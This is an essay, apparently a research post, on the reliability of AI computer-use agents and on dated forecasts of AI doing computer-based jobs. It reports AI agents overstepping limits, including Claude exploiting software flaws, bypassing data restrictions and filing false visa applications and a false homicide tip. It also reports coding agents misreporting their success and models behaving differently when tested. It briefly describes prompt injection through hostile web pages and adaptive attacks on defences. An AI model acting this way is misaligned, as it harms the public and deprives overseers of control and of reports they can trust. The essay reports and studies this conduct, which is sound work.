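In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion after testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, and the airline half of τ-bench, a customer-service test. The agents mostly called tools instead of operating a screen. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

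Part of the disagreement comes from the definition. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of reliability that did not simply rise with accuracy. For each task, they score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. It also scores 1 for no successes, because failing every time is perfectly consistent. A weak model that always fails the hard tasks can therefore score higher on consistency than a stronger one that sometimes solves them, which may be one reason smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones.

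Ranking agents by consistency, whether they are right or wrong, is odd, but it is useful to an office that plans around the tasks its agent always fails. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, reports separately how often repeated runs agree on the right answer and how often they agree on a wrong one.

*ComponentBench* (2026) tested several models twice on 278 computer-use tasks, with more than one method of operating the computer. GPT-5 mini, working from the pixels on the screen, scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse between runs. Gemini 3 Flash, using software that helps a model control a browser, averaged 95.1%, and only 2.5% of its tasks changed.

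The better agent's results changed far less between runs, but an agent that passes 95% of the time has few failures that could fall on different tasks. If each run's results had fallen on tasks by chance, about 50% of GPT-5 mini's would have changed and about 9% of Gemini's. The actual changes were 35% and 27% of the rates expected by chance. For three other results with the browser software, from GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this share was between 26% and 36%, with no clear connection to the scores. Better agents fail less often, and so surprise their users less often, but these results show little sign that their remaining failures are much more predictable.

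Rabanser and colleagues found uneven progress in other respects. Most models coped well when a tool timed out or a date format changed, but many still did worse when somebody rephrased the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but not consistently better at telling which particular answers were wrong. An agent that is 80% confident about every task and right about 80% of them has estimated its overall success rate correctly, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

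Success on a fixed test may not carry over to new tasks either. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set their own tasks for pairs of unnamed agents and judged the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, and users judged about 52% of their attempts correct. CoAct-1, which had led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 with 60.8%, managed 41.8%, well behind two models it had beaten there. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, and the percentages are out of date because all these systems are from 2025. Still, the change in ranking is a reason not to choose an agent by its OSWorld score alone.

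Companies seldom publish repeated runs, partly because of the expense. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this expense as a significant obstacle. Running OSWorld 2.0 three times at Claude Opus 4.8's $72 per task would cost about $23,000, which is a lot for a university but trivial for a company that sells agents.

### Costly errors

In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The researchers keep these results out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does great damage in the remaining 1%. They also note that in early 2025 Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking for confirmation,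 as it was supposed to do.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately tested only ordinary variation and accidental faults, so their results don't measure how often an attacker could misdirect an agent with hostile text on a web page. Running ordinary tasks more times wouldn't measure this either, because an attacker can keep trying different wordings and reuse whichever works. Rabanser and colleagues cite work by Nasr, Carlini and others (2025) in which attacks adapted to a particular defence got past it.

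The risk to a user depends on how often an attack works and how often the agent encounters one. If hostile pages misdirect an agent once in a hundred encounters, and the agent encounters one a week, the chance of at least one misdirection in a year is 41%. An agent that stays on a company's internal sites would face far less risk than one that reads emails from strangers, even if both run on the same model.

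Agents can also do harm without an attacker. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken actions on real websites that it should not have. In some cases it submitted sensitive forms, and in others it exploited basic software flaws or worked around data access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip, claiming to have seen somebody who matched a description. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude also filed 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had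 not processed any of the applications when they came to light.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The report describes cases but doesn't give the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate an error rate. It does show that operating a computer well is not enough. Filling in a visa form is hard for an agent, and a test that checked only whether the form was complete might have given Claude a full score for sending a false application to a real government.

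These actions took place in tests and inside Anthropic, and customers' experience may differ. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its behaviour, and telling it the wrong purpose made its behaviour worse. Such tests may therefore overstate error rates in ordinary work.

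Agents do sometimes misreport their success in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. Computer-use agents may do this more or less often, but a 2% rate would be a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's own report to decide what to check.

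### How reliable is reliable enough?

Whether an inconsistent agent is good enough to use depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anybody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

If an agent doing a low-stakes errand, such as putting a week's groceries in an online basket, saves the user ten minutes when it succeeds and wastes twenty when it fails, it breaks even at a success rate of two-thirds. Most people would want a higher rate, since failures are annoying as well as slow. Someone who gives the agent one errand a day and will put up with one failure a month needs a success rate of about 97%.

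Suppose an agent saves two minutes on each payment it makes, worth $1 at a wage of $30 an hour, and a wrong payment costs $300 on average in losses and time spent recovering the money. The agent saves money only if fewer than about one payment in 300 is wrong. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 900 payments in a row without a mistake. A business that makes a thousand payments a month would have about three errors a month at the break-even rate, and would probably want a much stricter limit.

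Only wrong payments need to be this rare. An agent that stops and asks for help with one bill in ten causes its user little trouble. A sensible standard for payments would therefore combine a modest success rate with a very low limit on harmful mistakes. A person who approves payments can catch many of those mistakes, but doing so takes some of the two minutes.

Other industries set such limits in advance. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something similar for agents in finance. Testers would set minimum results before the runs begin, and do more runs where mistakes are more serious. They would report each measure separately, so that a high success rate could not make up for frequent prohibited actions.

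None of the dated predictions, from Adept's in 2022 to Douglas's in 2025, set a standard for how consistently an agent must succeed. Rabbit and Douglas used the word "reliably" without giving a number. Bricken came closer by discussing improvement from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, but he didn't say when an agent would reach any of those levels. The survey, the two markets and *AI 2027* specified OSWorld scores, which don't require an agent to repeat a success.

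Amodei's 80% or 90% comes closest to a stated level of reliability. Either figure would make the grocery errand worthwhile on the assumptions above, but neither would satisfy the person who accepts one failure a month. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time could be trusted to make payments alone only if fewer than about one in thirty of its failures were wrong payments, and Amodei set no limit on wrong payments.

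## Forecasts for the end of 2026 and after

Five well-known forecasts about AI and computer work were still unresolved in early December 2026. All of them describe an AI that could do all or most of a job done at a computer. That takes more than reliable computer use, because the job may also require working out what a client wants.

| Forecaster | Made in | What AI would do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
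| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Work like a remote employee | By about the end of 2027 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Use every interface open to a digital worker, among other things | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Elon Musk | February 2026 | Anything a person with a computer can do | By the end of 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | February 2026 | Most white-collar tasks | By August 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Replace a video editor with six months' experience | Between February 2027 and February 2029 |

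### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan, sent on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) defined "powerful AI" by four properties. The system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It would "navigate all interfaces available to a human doing digital work today", including controlling a mouse and keyboard, browsing the internet and handling text, audio and video. It would work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

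In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, it wrote that it expected that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The first version gives only an earliest date, like Suleyman's "as little as two years" in 2023, so a late arrival couldn't prove it wrong. The website version would be wrong if such systems hadn't emerged by around March 2027.

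Amodei has been less definite than his company's website. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel read him the website's firmer forecast, leaving out the part about working for days or weeks. Amodei answered that his "hunch" was 2026 or perhaps 2027, and that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

Anthropic also made a later forecast in the submission, without a hedge, and it is the easiest one to hold the company to: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends on 20 January 2029.

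Anthropic had a reason to stress urgency, since it was asking for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. But Amodei had published his views on powerful AI in an essay five months earlier, so the company didn't invent the idea to support these requests.

The part of the forecast about interfaces has gone well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic cited at the time as evidence that powerful AI was coming soon, scored 28% on OSWorld. The best official score on the repaired test is now 90.2%. However, Anthropic set no success rate, so whether the forecast has come true depends on what "navigate" means. Agents could arguably find their way around ordinary programs before Anthropic made the forecast, but they are not yet as dependable as the people who use those programs for a living. "All interfaces" also includes the design program and the hotel-booking site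 that gave agents trouble in OSWorld 2.0.

The full forecast requires all four properties in one system, so it can fail even if computer use is perfect. The long-task property looks like a serious obstacle. The best agents still leave more than half of OSWorld 2.0's tasks unfinished, and most of those take a person hours rather than days. The agents also tend to guess when they should ask. The website's version of the forecast is still open, but agents would have to improve very quickly to meet it by March.

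### Amodei's video editor

Amodei made his latest forecast in the same interview, where he said that computer use still had to pass "a point of reliability". Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI editor as with a human one, after each had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed "one to two years, maybe one to three years".

He called this "more like a 50/50 thing", so if no such editor exists by February 2029, that will count only a little against him. He was much surer about the long run. At different points in the interview, he put the chance of AI this capable within ten years at between 90% and 99%.

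The standard is unusually concrete for a forecast about a whole job because one named employer, Patel, can apply it. He could send the same raw interviews to a person and an AI for a month, then choose between the finished versions without knowing who had made which. The AI would also have to start work by August 2028 to have six months of experience by the end of Amodei's range, so a product released in January 2029 would come too late.

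Amodei's answer relied on general control of a computer screen. Today's agents can already do much of the on-screen research he had in mind. Learning one employer's taste is harder, and he expected two things to help with that.

One is context, the material a model can take into account at once. Amodei said that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) could amount to days or weeks of human learning. The other is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job. He saw "a good chance" of solving this within a year or two, but thought AI might not need it for most purposes.

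Patel objected that context lengths had hardly grown for about two years, and that people found models worse at using very long contexts. Amodei replied that both were engineering problems. He said a model can perform worse if its developers train it on short contexts and then offer it with long ones, and that storing long contexts for every user takes a lot of memory.

Computer use makes the memory problem worse, because screenshots take up more room than text. If a screenshot uses 1,500 tokens, a million tokens hold about 670 screenshots, not many more than the 500 steps an agent could take on a single OSWorld 2.0 task. Six months of editing would need far more than that. An agent can keep written notes instead, but it has to recognise which of Patel's remarks are worth writing down.

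Patel also had a reason to doubt that an AI with the skills for a job could do the job. In 2023, Amodei had told him that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thought this had come true, but he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. Similarly, agents could pass every test of clicking and typing without replacing video editors.

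### Musk's digital human

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the boldest of the five forecasts, with the earliest deadline. He told Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that he would be surprised if nobody had solved "digital human emulation" by the end of 2026. He meant an AI that could do "anything that a human with access to a computer could do". He expected every AI company to attempt it, so a rival's success would count.

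Musk thought customer service would come first and called it "probably not difficult to solve for". He put its value at close to a trillion dollars a year. He argued that an AI that can use the same programs as an outsourced call centre avoids the slow work of connecting to each company's systems. It could then move up to harder software, such as the programs engineers use to design chips and machine parts.

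This is a good argument for screen agents in general, but it doesn't address reliability. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents made wrong charges and refunds even though they didn't have to click on anything.

Musk planned to copy Tesla's approach to driving, and he called the result "a self-driving computer, essentially". He said a Tesla takes in video at 36 frames a second and sends commands 18 times a second. The usual cycle of taking a screenshot and then acting is fast enough for filling in a form but far too slow for anything that moves quickly.

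Collison pointed out that demonstrations of self-driving cars were already very impressive ten years earlier, yet services such as Waymo were only now expanding. He was asking about household robots, but his objection applies equally to a computer agent modelled on the cars. Musk replied that his engineers had already worked on robots for five or six years and could reuse much of what they had built for driving. This only partly answers the objection. Reusing the technology may shorten the work before a first demonstration, but developers spent most of those ten years getting the cars to handle rare situations, and office software has many rare situations too.

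### From Macrohard to Groktimus

Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced the project behind the forecast in August 2025 under the name Macrohard, a joke about Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the project was on "pause" because its leader, Toby Pohlen, had left a few weeks after taking charge. Heise's *Macrohard* adds that xAI had suspended a data project involving 600 outside workers.

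Meanwhile, Tesla was speeding up work on its own agent, Digital Optimus, named after the company's humanoid robot. Molla reports in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters* that xAI had been training Macrohard on screenshots, while Tesla's agent followed the screen continuously. Musk then announced that the two companies would work together. The joint system was to run on the cheap chip Tesla puts in its cars and use xAI's expensive Nvidia hardware only sparingly.

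Musk's companies have since produced Grok Bot, which went on early release to some paying subscribers on 11 August, according to the Chinese news report *Grok Bot数字同事上线* (新浪网, 2026). It is a team of agents that work around the clock on their own cloud computers. Its makers present it as a digital colleague, which is close to what Musk described, but the launch doesn't show how much of a colleague's work it can do.

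The real-time agent appeared later. In October, Musk said that Digital Optimus could get about halfway through the campaign of the fantasy action game Diablo by watching the screen, and was good at the shooting game Counter-Strike. He gave no video or scores, according to BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk*. At the beginning of December, his companies showed the agent, renamed Groktimus, playing Diablo IV in a live broadcast.

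The fullest account is henry (2026), *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Groktimus played Diablo IV on the "hard" setting in a group with three people, finished an objective and returned to town for the reward. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said it takes in streaming video and outputs mouse and keyboard actions, as a person would. It combines a small, fast network, which processes the last five seconds of video and controls the character, with a larger Grok model, which plans tactics and decides which skills to develop.

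Some viewers doubted that the AI was playing alone. The broadcast showed which keys and mouse buttons were active, but a script or a person could also have sent those commands. Viewers on a Korean forum thought they saw a person briefly intervene. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) also reports calls for technical verification. Musk had warned that the broadcast might be embarrassing.

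If Groktimus did play Diablo unaided, it can react to a constantly changing screen, which screenshot agents are very bad at. The same ability might help it handle the drifting advertisement in OSWorld 2.0. But Diablo is a poor test of office work, because a player who misses an attack can quickly try again, while a payment sent to the wrong account may be lost. The game also shows players what to do next and whether they have done it, and office instructions are rarely as clear. Tesla has advertised for staff to build agents that browse the web and use professional programs, so it may produce better evidence later.

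Musk's forecast is too early unless something extraordinary happens before 31 December. Because it covers "anything", a single ordinary task that people can do and agents can't is enough to refute it. OSWorld 2.0 contains dozens of tasks that its testers completed and the best agents usually don't. The narrower forecast about customer service had no date, so nobody can score it.

He has already set another date. According to henry, the software is supposed to move into Tesla's physical robot in 2027, and the robot will sit at a computer and play the games by hand. It is unclear how this would help with office work.

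### Suleyman's 18 months

Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 11 February 2026 that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do their work "sitting down at a computer", and that most of their tasks "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 ...", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. This forecast is firmer than his million-dollar test because "within" sets an outer limit of 11 August 2027.

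Press coverage again went further than Suleyman did. Fortune (2026) described his timeline as 18 months until law and business graduates were "out of luck". He had spoken about tasks, and people whose tasks change may keep their jobs. Futurism stayed closer to his words but called the projection "extremely questionable". Suleyman also has a commercial interest in the projection, since Microsoft sells its AI assistant Copilot to the offices he was describing.

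"Most of those tasks" is ambiguous. Suppose an accountant's 40-hour week consists of 20 kinds of task. If AI takes over 12 short ones that fill eight hours, it has automated most of the tasks but only a fifth of the working hours.

The two halves of the forecast also need different evidence. Researchers can test whether AI performs at a human level, but showing that work is "fully automated" requires evidence that companies have handed it over to AI with nobody checking. Amodei made the same distinction between what AI can do and what companies have adopted in his February interview. He said large companies were adopting Claude Code faster than they usually adopt new technology, but were still many months behind start-ups because they had to satisfy their lawyers and security staff and persuade several layers of management. He thought AI might reach the level of "a country of geniuses" within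 two years, and that the trillions of dollars in revenue might take up to five years more.

Patel called this explanation "cope". He argued that an AI can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and that its copies can share what any one of them learns. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet companies do it all the time. He concluded that if companies are slow to hand work to AI, the most likely reason is that it can't do the work.

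For long office tasks in 2026, the evidence favours Patel's view. Agents still make mistakes that a customer would have to find, so it makes sense to check their work. Amodei's point will matter more as mistakes become rare, because a law firm may keep requiring a partner's signature for years after it has stopped being useful. The dispute doesn't affect Suleyman's forecast, which will have been wrong if firms haven't automated the tasks by August 2027, whatever the reason.

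Agents could plausibly do most tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0 by Suleyman's date. The best rate of full completion on that test rose from about 21% in June to between 32% and 44% by late November, depending on the source. If the odds of success keep growing at the same pace, the rate will be between 58% and 86% by August 2027. That range is very rough, because it rests on two data points, the test's grading changed between them, and the remaining tasks are probably the hardest.

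Full automation by Suleyman's deadline looks much less likely. Accountants are one of his examples, but companies that sell tax agents still recommend that a professional review the returns. Patel gives even odds that AI will be able to do a small business's taxes by 2028, which is after Suleyman's deadline.

### Aschenbrenner's remote workers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the oldest of these forecasts. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected them to become something like drop-in remote workers, agents that a company could hire like new employees and leave to work alone on a project for weeks.

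When he wrote this, the best agent completed 12% of OSWorld's tasks. He expected models to learn to use a computer as people do, as a step toward becoming remote workers. They have largely learned to do this on short tasks, well before the date he gave.

The rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast remains open until the end of 2027. He called it "strikingly plausible", which is not a probability, so he could fairly say that he never promised it. The forecast also sets two standards, one for doing an AI researcher's work and one for doing a remote worker's. AI researchers largely write code and run experiments, which an agent can do through typed commands. AI could therefore meet the first standard and still be a poor remote worker for a travel agency or a hospital's billing office.

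Companies already sell products modeled on remote workers, such as Grok Bot and OpenAI's dot. But "drop-in" means that the employer doesn't have to change how the office works to accommodate the agent, and a fair test would measure how much of a supervisor's time the agent takes up in its second month. An employer would probably dismiss a human within the first month for finishing fewer than half of their 90-minute assignments and handing in some of the others as though they were complete.

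### Surveys and graded forecasts

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, asking for forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The survey closed on 25 January. The forecasts run to the end of the year, so nobody can grade them fully before January 2027.

The median participant in the previous survey expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, which would include anything done at a computer. Participants as a group had been about right on the 2025 benchmarks. In its review of the survey, the project wrote that, taken naively, this suggests AI is roughly on schedule for 2030.

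The word "naively" matters here because participants who expected human-level AI later than 2030 had predicted the scores about as well as the rest, so we can't tell from the scores which group is right. The forecasts were also about right on average, which hid a large underestimate on OSWorld. Staff at the AI Futures Project tended to overestimate instead. Three of them finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and each did worst relative to other participants on a benchmark where they had expected too much.

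Forecasts with a one-year deadline have a longer record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions, each with a named event or threshold, and the following year's edition grades them. Computer use is not one of the nine topics it sorts past predictions into, but the record is still a useful guide to how often specific, dated claims about AI come true. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The 2025 batch did worse than average, with two right, five partly right and three wrong.

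The writers grade themselves, and they choose events that are unlikely to happen in any given year, so getting about half right is respectable. They found that their misses were more about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this wrong a year later, though it has since come true. They defend this strictness by arguing that a prediction isn't a forecast unless it can be wrong about its date. By that rule, Musk will be wrong if his digital human hasn't arrived by 1 January, even if it arrives that spring.
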